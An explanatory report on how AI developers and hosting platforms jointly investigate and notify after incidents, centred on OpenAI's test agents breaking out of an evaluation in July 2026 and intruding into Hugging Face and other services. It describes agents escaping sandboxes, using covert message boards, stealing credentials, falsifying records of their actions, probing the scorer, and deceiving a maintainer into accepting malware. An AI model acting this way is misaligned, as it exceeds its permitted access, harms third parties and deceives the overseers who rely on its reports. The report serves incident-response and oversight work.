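# How AI developers and hosting platforms investigate and disclose safety incidents together

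## Who is involved and what each party knows

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour causes, or nearly causes, harm or unauthorised access. When an incident happens on computers that the system's developer does not own, the developer and the computers' owner each have part of the record, so they have to work together to find out what happened. In July 2026, for instance, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's models and data. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to work through a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

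### The parties

The developer is the company that trains and runs the AI model involved in an incident. A hosting platform is a company that stores or runs other people's models, datasets, code or applications. Hugging Face is a public platform where people upload models and datasets for others to download or build on. When Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face, Nvidia's chief executive said the platform had more than 18 million developers, researchers and creators, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Modal, another hosting platform, rents customers computing power to run their own applications.

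Those customers are a separate party, and an incident can harm them without harming the platform. During the July intrusion, the agents took over an application that a Modal customer was running and used it as a staging post. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Modal confirmed that the agents had not breached its underlying platform. An "affected party" is any organisation or person whose systems, accounts or data an incident touched, so the term can cover both a platform and its customers. One company can also hold several roles, as OpenAI did in July when it was both the developer and a Hugging Face customer.

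Developers sometimes have an outside evaluation contractor test their models. The contractor may run the tests on its own machines, in which case it holds part of the record. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, names one such firm, Irregular, and notes that OpenAI treated incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. The people who wrote a test may have no role in running it. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face stated that ExploitGym's maintainers had no involvement in how OpenAI ran it, in a timeline quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

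A software vendor becomes involved when the incident passes through a product that neither company wrote. In July that product was Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing and distributing software packages. JFrog knew the code and could fix it, but OpenAI ran its own copy inside its own network, so JFrog could not see what agents were doing on it.

Police, regulators and, in the United States, state attorneys general usually start with what a company chooses or is required to tell them, though some can demand more. Both companies also brought in outside help. OpenAI worked with the security firm CrowdStrike and invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to examine how the agents had behaved.

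### Incidents, vulnerabilities and kinds of disclosure

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, while an incident is an event, and either can occur without the other. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog about an Artifactory flaw that its agents had exploited inside OpenAI's own research environment. The break-in at Hugging Face's production systems began five days later, through other weaknesses, so JFrog could repair the Artifactory flaw without learning about Hugging Face. By the end of the month, the release notes for a new Artifactory version listed eight catalogued vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI, according to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. That count does not show how many organisations the agents had reached.

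In the reverse case, also in July, the agents found a credential (a password, token or key that gives access to an account) exposed on the public internet and used it to enter an account at a storage company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The company's software had not failed, so the company had nothing to patch even though someone's account had been broken into.

Companies report incidents to different audiences in different ways. Notification means telling an affected party privately, public disclosure means publishing an account, and an incident report is a required or voluntary filing with a regulator or government body. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted publicly on 16 July, touches on all three. In it, the company promised to contact any affected partners and customers directly and said it had already reported the incident to law enforcement. Someone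 who finds a flaw can also report it to the vendor. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder does this privately and publishes details only after a fix or an agreed deadline.

An organisation can notify those affected by an incident without telling the public. This gap is part of the complaint that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents. According to Inc. Russia, the state alleges that OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations that its agents had got into their systems, but that most of those episodes had not become public. SGGP's Vietnamese report *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* says the complaint lists more than 80 incidents that OpenAI admitted to investigators, 27 of which were made public. The larger figure counts the times OpenAI reported losing control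 of agents during testing, not confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### Who holds which evidence

The developer's main record is the transcript, a log of one agent's run with its inputs, tool calls and outputs. If the developer keeps the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting or answering, the transcript includes that too. Run identifiers link each transcript to a particular test and model. The platform sees the activity that reaches its own systems.

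| Party | Evidence it holds | What it lacks on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Transcripts, run identifiers, internal security alerts, the model itself | Confirmation of what the agents reached on the platform, and how sensitive it was |
| Hosting platform | Access logs, account histories, knowledge of what the intruder read, copied or changed | Whose model it was, what task it had, why it acted |
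| Platform's customer | Logs of its own application or account, knowledge of which activity was its own | Where the intruder came from and where it went next |
| Software vendor | Source code, the ability to confirm and fix a flaw | Whether anyone has used the flaw, and against whom |

In mid-July, Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events and was working out which credentials the intruder had touched, but it could not tell which model was responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its research network, but at that point had no indication that the activity was connected to Hugging Face's announcement three days earlier.

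Even after OpenAI came forward, the two companies' accounts did not obviously match. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said that Hugging Face had described "a materially different attack path". Each company's account started roughly where its own records did, OpenAI's with agents getting out of a test environment and Hugging Face's with a malicious dataset arriving in its processing pipeline. The accounts are compatible, and OpenAI's later report includes both events.

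The platform's evidence is weakest on motive, because access logs can show that a file was copied but can hardly show why. Hugging Face's staff inferred that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI gave the same explanation in July. Investigators from METR and Redwood then examined about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to find answer keys.

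The developer's transcripts may be incomplete or, in places, false. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions, though always on a small scale. The datasets also missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. A platform's logs are a valuable outside check on the transcripts, partly because the developer's agents did not write them.

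Some of the evidence was on a machine outside both companies' networks, which the agents had used to launch the intrusion. Hugging Face's responders recovered agent logs from that machine while fighting off the intrusion, and the company's reconstruction relied heavily on them. Without those logs, Hugging Face would have known much less about its own break-in.

### Three directions of harm

Developers and platforms can end up investigating together for quite different reasons, and who needs what from whom depends on where the harm started.

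Incidents in which a developer's model harms a platform became prominent only in 2026. OpenAI now keeps a running public page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, with entries from July to September, and describes the Hugging Face intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind that it has identified from its models. The company first treated the intrusion as a security matter but later came to see it as a case of misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their tasks by methods their developer did not intend. Investigating such a case takes people who study training and behaviour to explain the model's conduct, as well as a security team to trace the intrusion. The developer is also in an awkward position, because its model caused the harm and it holds the best evidence about what happened.

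Harm can also run from a platform to the developers who use it. They store datasets, code and access tokens there, so a breach of the platform may be a breach of theirs. On 16 July Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, and said it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. In this situation the platform has nearly all the knowledge and the developer can do little except change its credentials and wait. (OpenAI's staff did not yet know that the intruder they were asking about was their own.)

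Finally, an outsider may misuse a model or a hosted file. In May 2026 somebody uploaded a counterfeit of an OpenAI release to Hugging Face, with the description copied word for word and a hidden program that stole information from Windows computers. Hive Security reported that it reached the top of the site's trending list, with over 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, before it was removed. The number of infected computers is unknown, and the download count is a poor guide to it. There were no transcripts to request because no OpenAI model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could confirm which release was genuine, and Hugging Face had the uploader's account and the download records. If the outsider had instead misused a model through the developer's service, the developer would have held the account records.

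At first, nobody may know which of these they are dealing with. In July, Hugging Face's responders thought the agents might be running on a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or on an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. Either would have pointed to an outside attacker, so they reasonably went to the police. On 20 July the company still had not publicly attributed the attack, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). It had not named a developer's internal test as a possibility.

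### What each party wants

A platform under attack first wants to get the intruder out and keep it out. It can close accounts and rebuild machines, but only the developer can stop the agents at their source. Both sides mostly agree on containment, but it can interfere with the later investigation, since rebuilding a machine or deleting an intruder's files can destroy evidence. OpenAI's responders had to preserve the files that agents had left on the Organization 1 account before removing them from public view.

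The platform, its customers and the police all want to know who was responsible, but a developer that identifies its own model faces legal exposure and bad press. Still, OpenAI named itself on 21 July, a day after finding evidence of the link, so the incentive to stay quiet is evidently not decisive. Speaking first also lets a developer give its own account. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the same day that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

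A vendor wants time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it, but other companies running the same software want to know immediately that they are at risk. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) mentioned a flaw in third-party software without naming the product, then identified it as Artifactory in an update a week later.

The companies also have other dealings with each other, some unrelated to the incident and some resulting from it. Hugging Face's responders had found that commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack data because the models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models. This was useful help from the company whose conduct Hugging Face was about to describe publicly. There is no sign that the help softened Hugging Face's account, and Willison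 called the timeline it published on 28 July "extremely detailed". A platform that depended more on the developer might have more to lose by being candid.

Outside investigators want the public to learn from an incident, which takes more access than a developer would ordinarily grant. METR's list of the access needed, reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, includes complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. Much of that is commercially secret. Investigators also want to be invited back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they knew their report might discourage developers from letting researchers in next time, and that this influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

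Authorities want to know about every incident, including those a company would rather handle by private notification. California alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents" it knew of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

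## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: how two investigations were joined

OpenAI's agents first read data from Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July 2026, but neither company knew whose agents they were until nine days later. Meanwhile, OpenAI was looking into odd behaviour on its own network and Hugging Face was tracing an unknown intruder. The companies connected the two investigations on 20 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found. OpenAI published most of the dates and times in its technical report of 26 August, which uses UTC.

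### Warnings inside OpenAI

The behaviour behind the break-in first appeared during training, two months earlier. At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI's Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton traced it to 7 May (Forlini, 2026), the day OpenAI began training an experimental model. Most of the model's agents were not supposed to reach the internet, but they could fetch software packages through OpenAI's copy of Artifactory. Within a week, some were leaving notes for each other there, at first to ask for missing files.

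By 26 May, agents had used Artifactory to get onto the internet. At about that time, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the July intrusion, agents doing unrelated research used exposed tokens to create a repository and a small relay application on Hugging Face through other people's accounts. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this activity to the intrusion.

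The next warning came on 27 June, when a security monitoring tool flagged a sweep of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI reacted more strongly only after the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders investigating the outage found that someone had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement system. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Responders had identified the agents' message board on 27 June, but the leaders in charge of detecting and responding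 to incidents still did not appreciate that it existed or why it mattered.

### The intrusion and Hugging Face's disclosure

Agents regained internet access at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt Artifactory came online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used exposed user credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's dataset processing to run commands on 41 production workers, the processes that prepare datasets for display. They gained administrator access to parts of the company's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, which Schneier quotes, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to the tests.

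OpenAI dates the first confirmed disclosure of data from a Hugging Face worker to 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. The last action Hugging Face could recover was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, about 58 hours later. Most of the intrusion fell on a weekend, which may have slowed the response. Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week".

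By the time Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had closed the flaws used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines, begun replacing credentials and told law enforcement. It did not yet know which model was behind the attack. Its post contained no indicators of compromise, such as account names or addresses, that another company could have looked for in its own logs.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies were now discussing the same event, but only Hugging Face appeared to have had an intruder. OpenAI was still running ExploitGym evaluations at the time.

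### The match of 20 July

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the accounts that controlled Artifactory. The alert gave no indication that Hugging Face was involved. Responders linked the alert to an ExploitGym run and began shutting down the active runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's credential stores.

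Responders then found that an earlier ExploitGym run had used a file stored publicly at Organization 1, the unnamed storage company. They analysed the file and identified a single account there that agents had been using for external storage. They preserved the account's contents and, on 20 July, found Hugging Face credentials among them.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so it could rotate the credentials (replace them so the old ones stopped working). Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them during its response to the break-in. OpenAI's agents had therefore held credentials that Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken. Hugging Face then said its investigators had also come across the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account, which further linked the two investigations.

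Together, the three pieces of evidence made a coincidence unlikely, but they differ in strength. The stolen credential is the weakest, because two intruders can steal the same one, and OpenAI took the overlap to show only that the companies might be investigating the same incident. The storage account is better evidence, though its login had leaked in a public archive, where a second intruder could have found it. The hostname is the strongest, because it belonged to the server inside OpenAI's research network that the agents had taken over.

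OpenAI's speakers gave a simpler account at Black Hat. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises the video of the talk, says OpenAI realised what had happened when it learned that the credentials had already been revoked. The August report adds the hostname and the account, both of which came from Hugging Face. It does not explain when Hugging Face found the hostname or whether its staff could tell that it was OpenAI's. If the name was recognisable, Hugging Face may have been close to identifying OpenAI on its own.

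### Modal and Organization 1

The agents attacked Hugging Face largely through two outside services, not directly from OpenAI's network. Evidence from both services later helped to join the investigations.

The first was the Modal customer's application, which belonged to CyberGym, a different cybersecurity benchmark from the one the agents were taking. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* explains that the customer had designed the application to compile and run code from anyone on the internet and had left it open without a login. The agents first ran code there on 9 July and later relayed requests through it.

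Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI named Modal in the accounts they published in the last week of July (Fortune, 2026). Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed to Reuters and then to other outlets on 28 July that the company was connected to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) then called Modal the second company that the agents had hacked. This is misleading because the agents broke into a Modal customer's container (the sealed-off space in which the customer's application ran), not into Modal's platform. The container was also the outside machine from which Hugging Face's responders recovered the agents' logs.

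From 9 to 13 July, the agents stored stolen credentials, copied responses and attack files in the account they had entered at Organization 1. Some of the files related to Hugging Face and others to a separate attack on OpenAI's own Artifactory. Because the agents mixed the two, responders investigating a problem on OpenAI's network ended up with Hugging Face's credentials.

OpenAI found no evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond the use of that account. In its 28 July update, OpenAI counted four accounts on four services connected to the Hugging Face incident. The agents had used one as a relay and another as storage, which fits the Modal customer's account and the Organization 1 user's account. They had only read from the other two and had not used them to break into Hugging Face.

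### How long it took

The event table in OpenAI's report makes it possible to measure how late the match came.

| Event | Date | Days before the match |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team notices the message board and forbidden internet access | about 26 May | about 55 |
| Monitoring alert; the evaluation continues | 27 June | 23 |
| Responders find Artifactory compromised | 5 July | 15 |
| First confirmed access to Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | 9 |
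| Last action that Hugging Face recovered | 13 July | 7 |
| Hugging Face's public disclosure | 16 July | 4 |
| OpenAI's enquiry as a customer | 17 July | 3 |
| Alert that started OpenAI's investigation | 19 July | 1 |

The dates before first access matter more for judging whether the intrusion could have been avoided than the usual measure, the nine days between first access and attribution. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes part of this, writing that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

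The decision on 27 June looks the worst in hindsight. Responders already knew that agents were moving through the network by an unintended route, and they had two weeks to find out how. But all of the activity behind that alert was internal, and the agents were taking a test that required them to break into systems, so an on-call engineer could easily have thought they were just doing the test too well. That excuse is weaker for 5 July, when the agents had taken over a shared system and disabled it. OpenAI repaired the flaw and removed the shared credential, but two days later it resumed testing with agents that were still looking for a way out, and they found one within about a day.

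By the time Hugging Face published its post, the damage there was over, but the intruder had not been identified. The exchange on 17 July was the best chance to identify it sooner. Hugging Face had just described an autonomous agent that apparently ran on security-research software and worked through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. OpenAI had been running agents on security tests in sandboxes during the same weekend, and had twice in the previous three weeks found such agents interfering with its systems. Someone who knew both facts might have asked whether the intruder was OpenAI's. The enquiry may well have come from people who did not know both, since the people who manage a company's supplier accounts seldom run its evaluations.

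Hugging Face could also have shortened the wait. If it had sent its large customers a confidential list of the accounts and hostnames it was finding, OpenAI could have searched for them that day, provided Hugging Face had already found the relevant ones. OpenAI's records contained evidence that on 12 July an agent had used Artifactory to bring a 731-megabyte private file from Hugging Face into OpenAI's research environment. A search for Hugging Face traffic alone might have missed this transfer, because OpenAI used the site regularly.

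Because of the delay after 13 July, Hugging Face and the police were looking for the wrong kind of attacker, and OpenAI could not warn the owners of the other accounts about a break-in it had not discovered. The delay also left OpenAI exposed. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used it to regain administrator access. A clean-up on 17 July might have removed the key material.

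### What the companies did for each other

After the companies made the link, OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym on 20 July and cut back the research environment's connections to the internet. It announced its responsibility on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work using the family of models mainly responsible, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

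OpenAI helped Hugging Face most by explaining what Hugging Face's own logs could not show. Hugging Face's technical timeline, published in the last week of July, relies on OpenAI's public statement for how the agents got out of their test environment. OpenAI also contributed to the timeline directly. Hugging Face shared information with OpenAI too, starting with the three matching details on 20 July. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done on both companies' networks.

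OpenAI also admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI's announcement quoted Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanking the company for its collaboration. However, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he wrote on 25 July that he had met OpenAI executives and asked for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, and for the details of the hack to be released so that others could study them.

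The details came out in stages. OpenAI updated its statement on 28 and 29 July, gave the Black Hat talk on 5 August and published its technical report on 26 August, 36 days after the first statement. The METR and Redwood review came out the same day as the report. OpenAI's July publications did not include some of the most important facts about the cooperation, such as how the match came about and how many warnings preceded it.

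### Who discovered what, and when the companies first spoke

OpenAI's July statement gives a misleading impression of the company's part in the discovery. It describes how the models reached Hugging Face's servers, and the next sentence reads: "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." A reader would naturally take "this anomalous activity" to mean the intrusion. The statement then credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own infrastructure before the two teams connected, but does not explain how they connected.

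The August report is much clearer. OpenAI's security team discovered unusual activity inside OpenAI, with no sign of a link to Hugging Face. The team learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's public post, and of OpenAI's connection to it through the credentials. The July sentence is therefore defensible if "this anomalous activity" means only what happened on OpenAI's network, but that is a generous reading. The August report's introduction is still a little flattering to OpenAI. It says that OpenAI determined the events were related and informed Hugging Face, but the fuller account later in the report shows that Hugging Face provided the details that confirmed the connection.

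Reuters' date for the first contact between OpenAI and Hugging Face needs correcting. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported that the two companies first communicated about the hack "on or around July 20", citing Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people. They filed the story on 24 July, and The Straits Times carried it as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI's later account puts the first contact on 17 July, and Willison's summary of the Black Hat talk lists it under the 16th. OpenAI's account is the firmer source for the exact day because it gives the date expressly, while Willison was condensing a talk.

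The two versions are probably compatible. Reuters' sources seem to have meant the first conversation about OpenAI's responsibility, and Wolf may not have known that OpenAI had written to Hugging Face earlier as one of its many customers. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hugging Face similarly told reporters that it had learned only that week that OpenAI was responsible. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when asked what they were, so it is unclear whether this was one of them.

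The rest of the story still appears mostly accurate. Reuters reported that OpenAI staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, but could not establish what had prompted them to look. It was probably the alert at 12:03 on the 19th.

### What worked and what depended on luck

The match came from fairly ordinary security work. OpenAI found another company's credentials and told that company, when it still had no firm reason to think its own agents were behind the break-in. If its responders had simply deleted the files in the storage account, they might never have seen the credentials.

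Hugging Face's reply mattered just as much, because it mentioned the hostname and the account, which gave OpenAI enough information to recognise the incident as its own. Hugging Face could have only thanked OpenAI, which would have been a normal way to treat a customer during a police matter. OpenAI's announcement a day later meant Hugging Face did not have to argue about who was responsible.

The timing, however, depended a lot on chance. Agents triggered the 19 July alert by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that attack was not part of the chain that led to Hugging Face. Without it, OpenAI would have had no alert to follow, and nothing in its report suggests that anyone there was about to look anyway. It also helped that the agents had kept material from both attacks in one account, when a more careful intruder would have used two.

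Hugging Face was also partly lucky in its evidence, because much of its reconstruction relied on logs recovered from the agents' staging post. The Record asked in July whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not found a model that would analyse it. OpenAI's own alert did not depend on that analysis, but OpenAI could connect the alert with Hugging Face only because Hugging Face had investigated far enough to recognise the credentials, the hostname and the account.

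Without this luck, the companies might still have found each other, because Hugging Face had the hostname and the police could have asked Organization 1 who had been using the account. That would probably have taken longer than four days, and the ExploitGym runs would have continued in the meantime.

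## Identifying the responsible developer and notifying those affected

OpenAI learned whose systems its agents had entered in July because it came across Hugging Face's credentials while investigating something else. A developer cannot count on that, so it needs a routine for recognising that its agents have left its systems, working out whose systems they reached, finding a person there who can act, and telling that person before it has all the facts. Developers had trouble with each of these steps in 2026.

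### Noticing that agents have left

Forbidden activity is easiest to recognize when agents should have no internet access, because any outside connection is then a fault. If the tester allows internet access, it needs another way to tell permitted activity from forbidden activity. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had this problem in an evaluation that began on 25 July. It gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It told them which simulated networks to attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

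On 28 July, UK AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the institute contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it. UK AISI identified 19 events that went beyond the scope of the test, two of which involved an OpenAI model.

Monitoring of this kind catches agents in time to stop them. Developers found other cases much later, by searching records of old runs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discovered three intrusions by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). A search like this can find activity that set off no alarm, but by then the affected organisation may have gone months without knowing about it.

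Outsiders sometimes notice an incident first. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged the episode and said it had not publicly disclosed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the activity. Reuters reported that the company's leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

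### Finding the owner and a person who can act

Investigators can usually identify an affected organisation quickly from its web address. In one test run by the contractor Irregular, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and an OpenAI model attacked the real website. Anyone reading the transcript could have seen which site the model attacked.

An address on a hosting platform may lead only to the platform, which then has to look up the customer whose account or application the agents used. In July, OpenAI counted four affected accounts on four services and promised to "notify service owners directly", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. This is sensible, since a developer often cannot tell who is behind an account, but the account holder then depends on the platform to pass the message on.

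The owners of small websites can be hard to reach. In September, Reuters (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised communication, citing six independent investigations. Reuters describes several of these sites, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts schoolteacher set up in 2008 and the personal websites of two Polish tech workers. None of those sites' owners answered Reuters' messages, and a developer would probably have had the same trouble.

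A developer in this position can contact the company that hosts the site, which may have the owner's billing details and can often remove harmful material itself. The *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* also allows OpenAI to publish a software flaw when it cannot reach the vendor or maintainer. But publishing the flaw is a poor substitute for notifying the owner if they have stopped looking at the site.

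### The Australian Medicare portal

Large organisations are easier to find, but a message can still go to the wrong person or team. This happened in September, when OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public-facing portal with aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. The Australian government said the agent had not accessed personal information.

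On 23 November, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which give the fullest account of what followed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to set out a timeline. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public.

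The agency's cybersecurity staff found the email at 2.12 pm the next day, during a daily sweep of the inbox. They started checking the reported flaw after the weekend and confirmed it on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until nine days after OpenAI's email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public on 24 September after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

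OpenAI took 83 days to notify the agency. About 54 days passed before its security team documented the incident, and another 29 before the company emailed the agency. The first delay is easier to excuse because the company had so many runs to search. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the second to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected, and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

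Kwon's explanation is understandable, but Services Australia probably had records that could have helped OpenAI answer some of its questions. The agency also had a public website with a flaw that somebody else could have exploited during those four weeks. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

The email's framing may also have delayed the agency's response. OpenAI presented it as a report of a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff tested whether the vulnerability was real. They might have moved faster if OpenAI had opened by saying that its agent had already accessed the server. OpenAI did write in the body of the email that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server.

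OpenAI was only partly to blame for the delay, since Services Australia left the message unread for almost 36 hours and then took days to alert the rest of the government. But a phone call to the agency or a national cybersecurity office would have avoided much of the delay. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now saw the need to go through "all the right channels".

### What a first notice needs

A first notice should let the recipient shut the intruder out and search its own logs without waiting for a second message. It needs:

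- **Times.** When the activity started and stopped, with the time zone. Associated Press dates the Medicare breach to 18 June and the Australian documents to 19 June, a difference that could send someone to the wrong day's logs.
- **Accounts and systems.** The accounts, files and servers that the agents touched, and the network addresses they came from.
- **Credentials to revoke.** Enough of each one for the recipient to recognise it. The sender should not put a whole working credential in an email.
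- **Confidence.** What the sender's records show, what it only suspects, and what it does not know.
- **A contact.** A named person who answers at any hour, and a way to check that the message is genuine, since an unexpected email about a break-in looks a lot like a scam.

The following notice is invented, as are the companies and people in it.

> **To:** Security team, Northgate Datasets
>
> **Subject:** Security incident: our AI agents entered an account on your service. Please act today
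>
> On 3 March, between 02:10 and 05:45 UTC, AI agents that Calder AI was testing logged in to the account "mfield-archive" on your service from the IP address 203.0.113.24. They used an access token they had found in a public code repository. The token begins "ngd_7Q". Please revoke it and tell the account's owner. We have confirmed the log-in from our records. We think the agents also copied the folder "survey-2025", but have not verified this. We do not know whether they entered other accounts. We have stopped the test and are keeping our records. Please keep your logs from 1 March onwards. Dana Whitlock is leading our response and will answer at any hour on the number below. To check that this message is genuine, please call the main number on our website and ask for case 0417. We will write again by 18:00 UTC tomorrow, even if we have nothing new.

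The notice contains no explanation of why the agents did it. The recipient does not need one to revoke a token, and the developer may take weeks to find out.

A person whom an agent has deceived needs different information. In a UK AISI test in the summer, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a GitHub repository into accepting malware. Such a maintainer needs a list of the false identities and the code submitted under them. The notice should also make clear that an AI model wrote the messages, since the maintainer may still believe they came from several real people.

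### Tools that shorten the search

Many organisations publish a security contact in a file called security.txt at a standard location on their website. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical specifications for the internet, published the format in 2022. The file must include a contact and an expiry date, so a developer can find the right address within seconds and see whether it is out of date. Hobby sites rarely have one. The file also cannot ensure that anyone reads the inbox promptly, which was the problem with the Medicare email.

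Platforms can more easily tell whose agent is visiting if developers make their agents' traffic identifiable. A developer can publish the network addresses its agents use, or have each agent include the company's name in its web requests. It can also add a cryptographic signature to each request, which the website checks against the developer's published key. A signature is more reliable than a name, which anyone can fake, because it is very difficult to forge without the developer's private key.

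Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI systems, found signs that agents had tried and failed to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. The attempts resembled activity that Transluce had already attributed to OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently link them to the company. Signatures might have shown which developer was responsible. Transluce reported the attempts to the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first one.

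Signing works only when an agent's traffic takes the route the developer intended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face relayed requests through a Modal customer's application, so the requests would have arrived without OpenAI's signature. A platform can therefore infer very little from a missing signature. Signing is more useful for identifying agents that misbehave over a connection they were allowed to use.

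Secret scanning detects leaked credentials. Companies that issue access tokens register the token format with a code-hosting platform, which searches public files for matching text and reports matches to the issuer. The issuer can then revoke the token and warn its owner. This can happen before anyone misuses the token, and doesn't require identifying an intruder first. GitHub runs a well-known programme of this kind.

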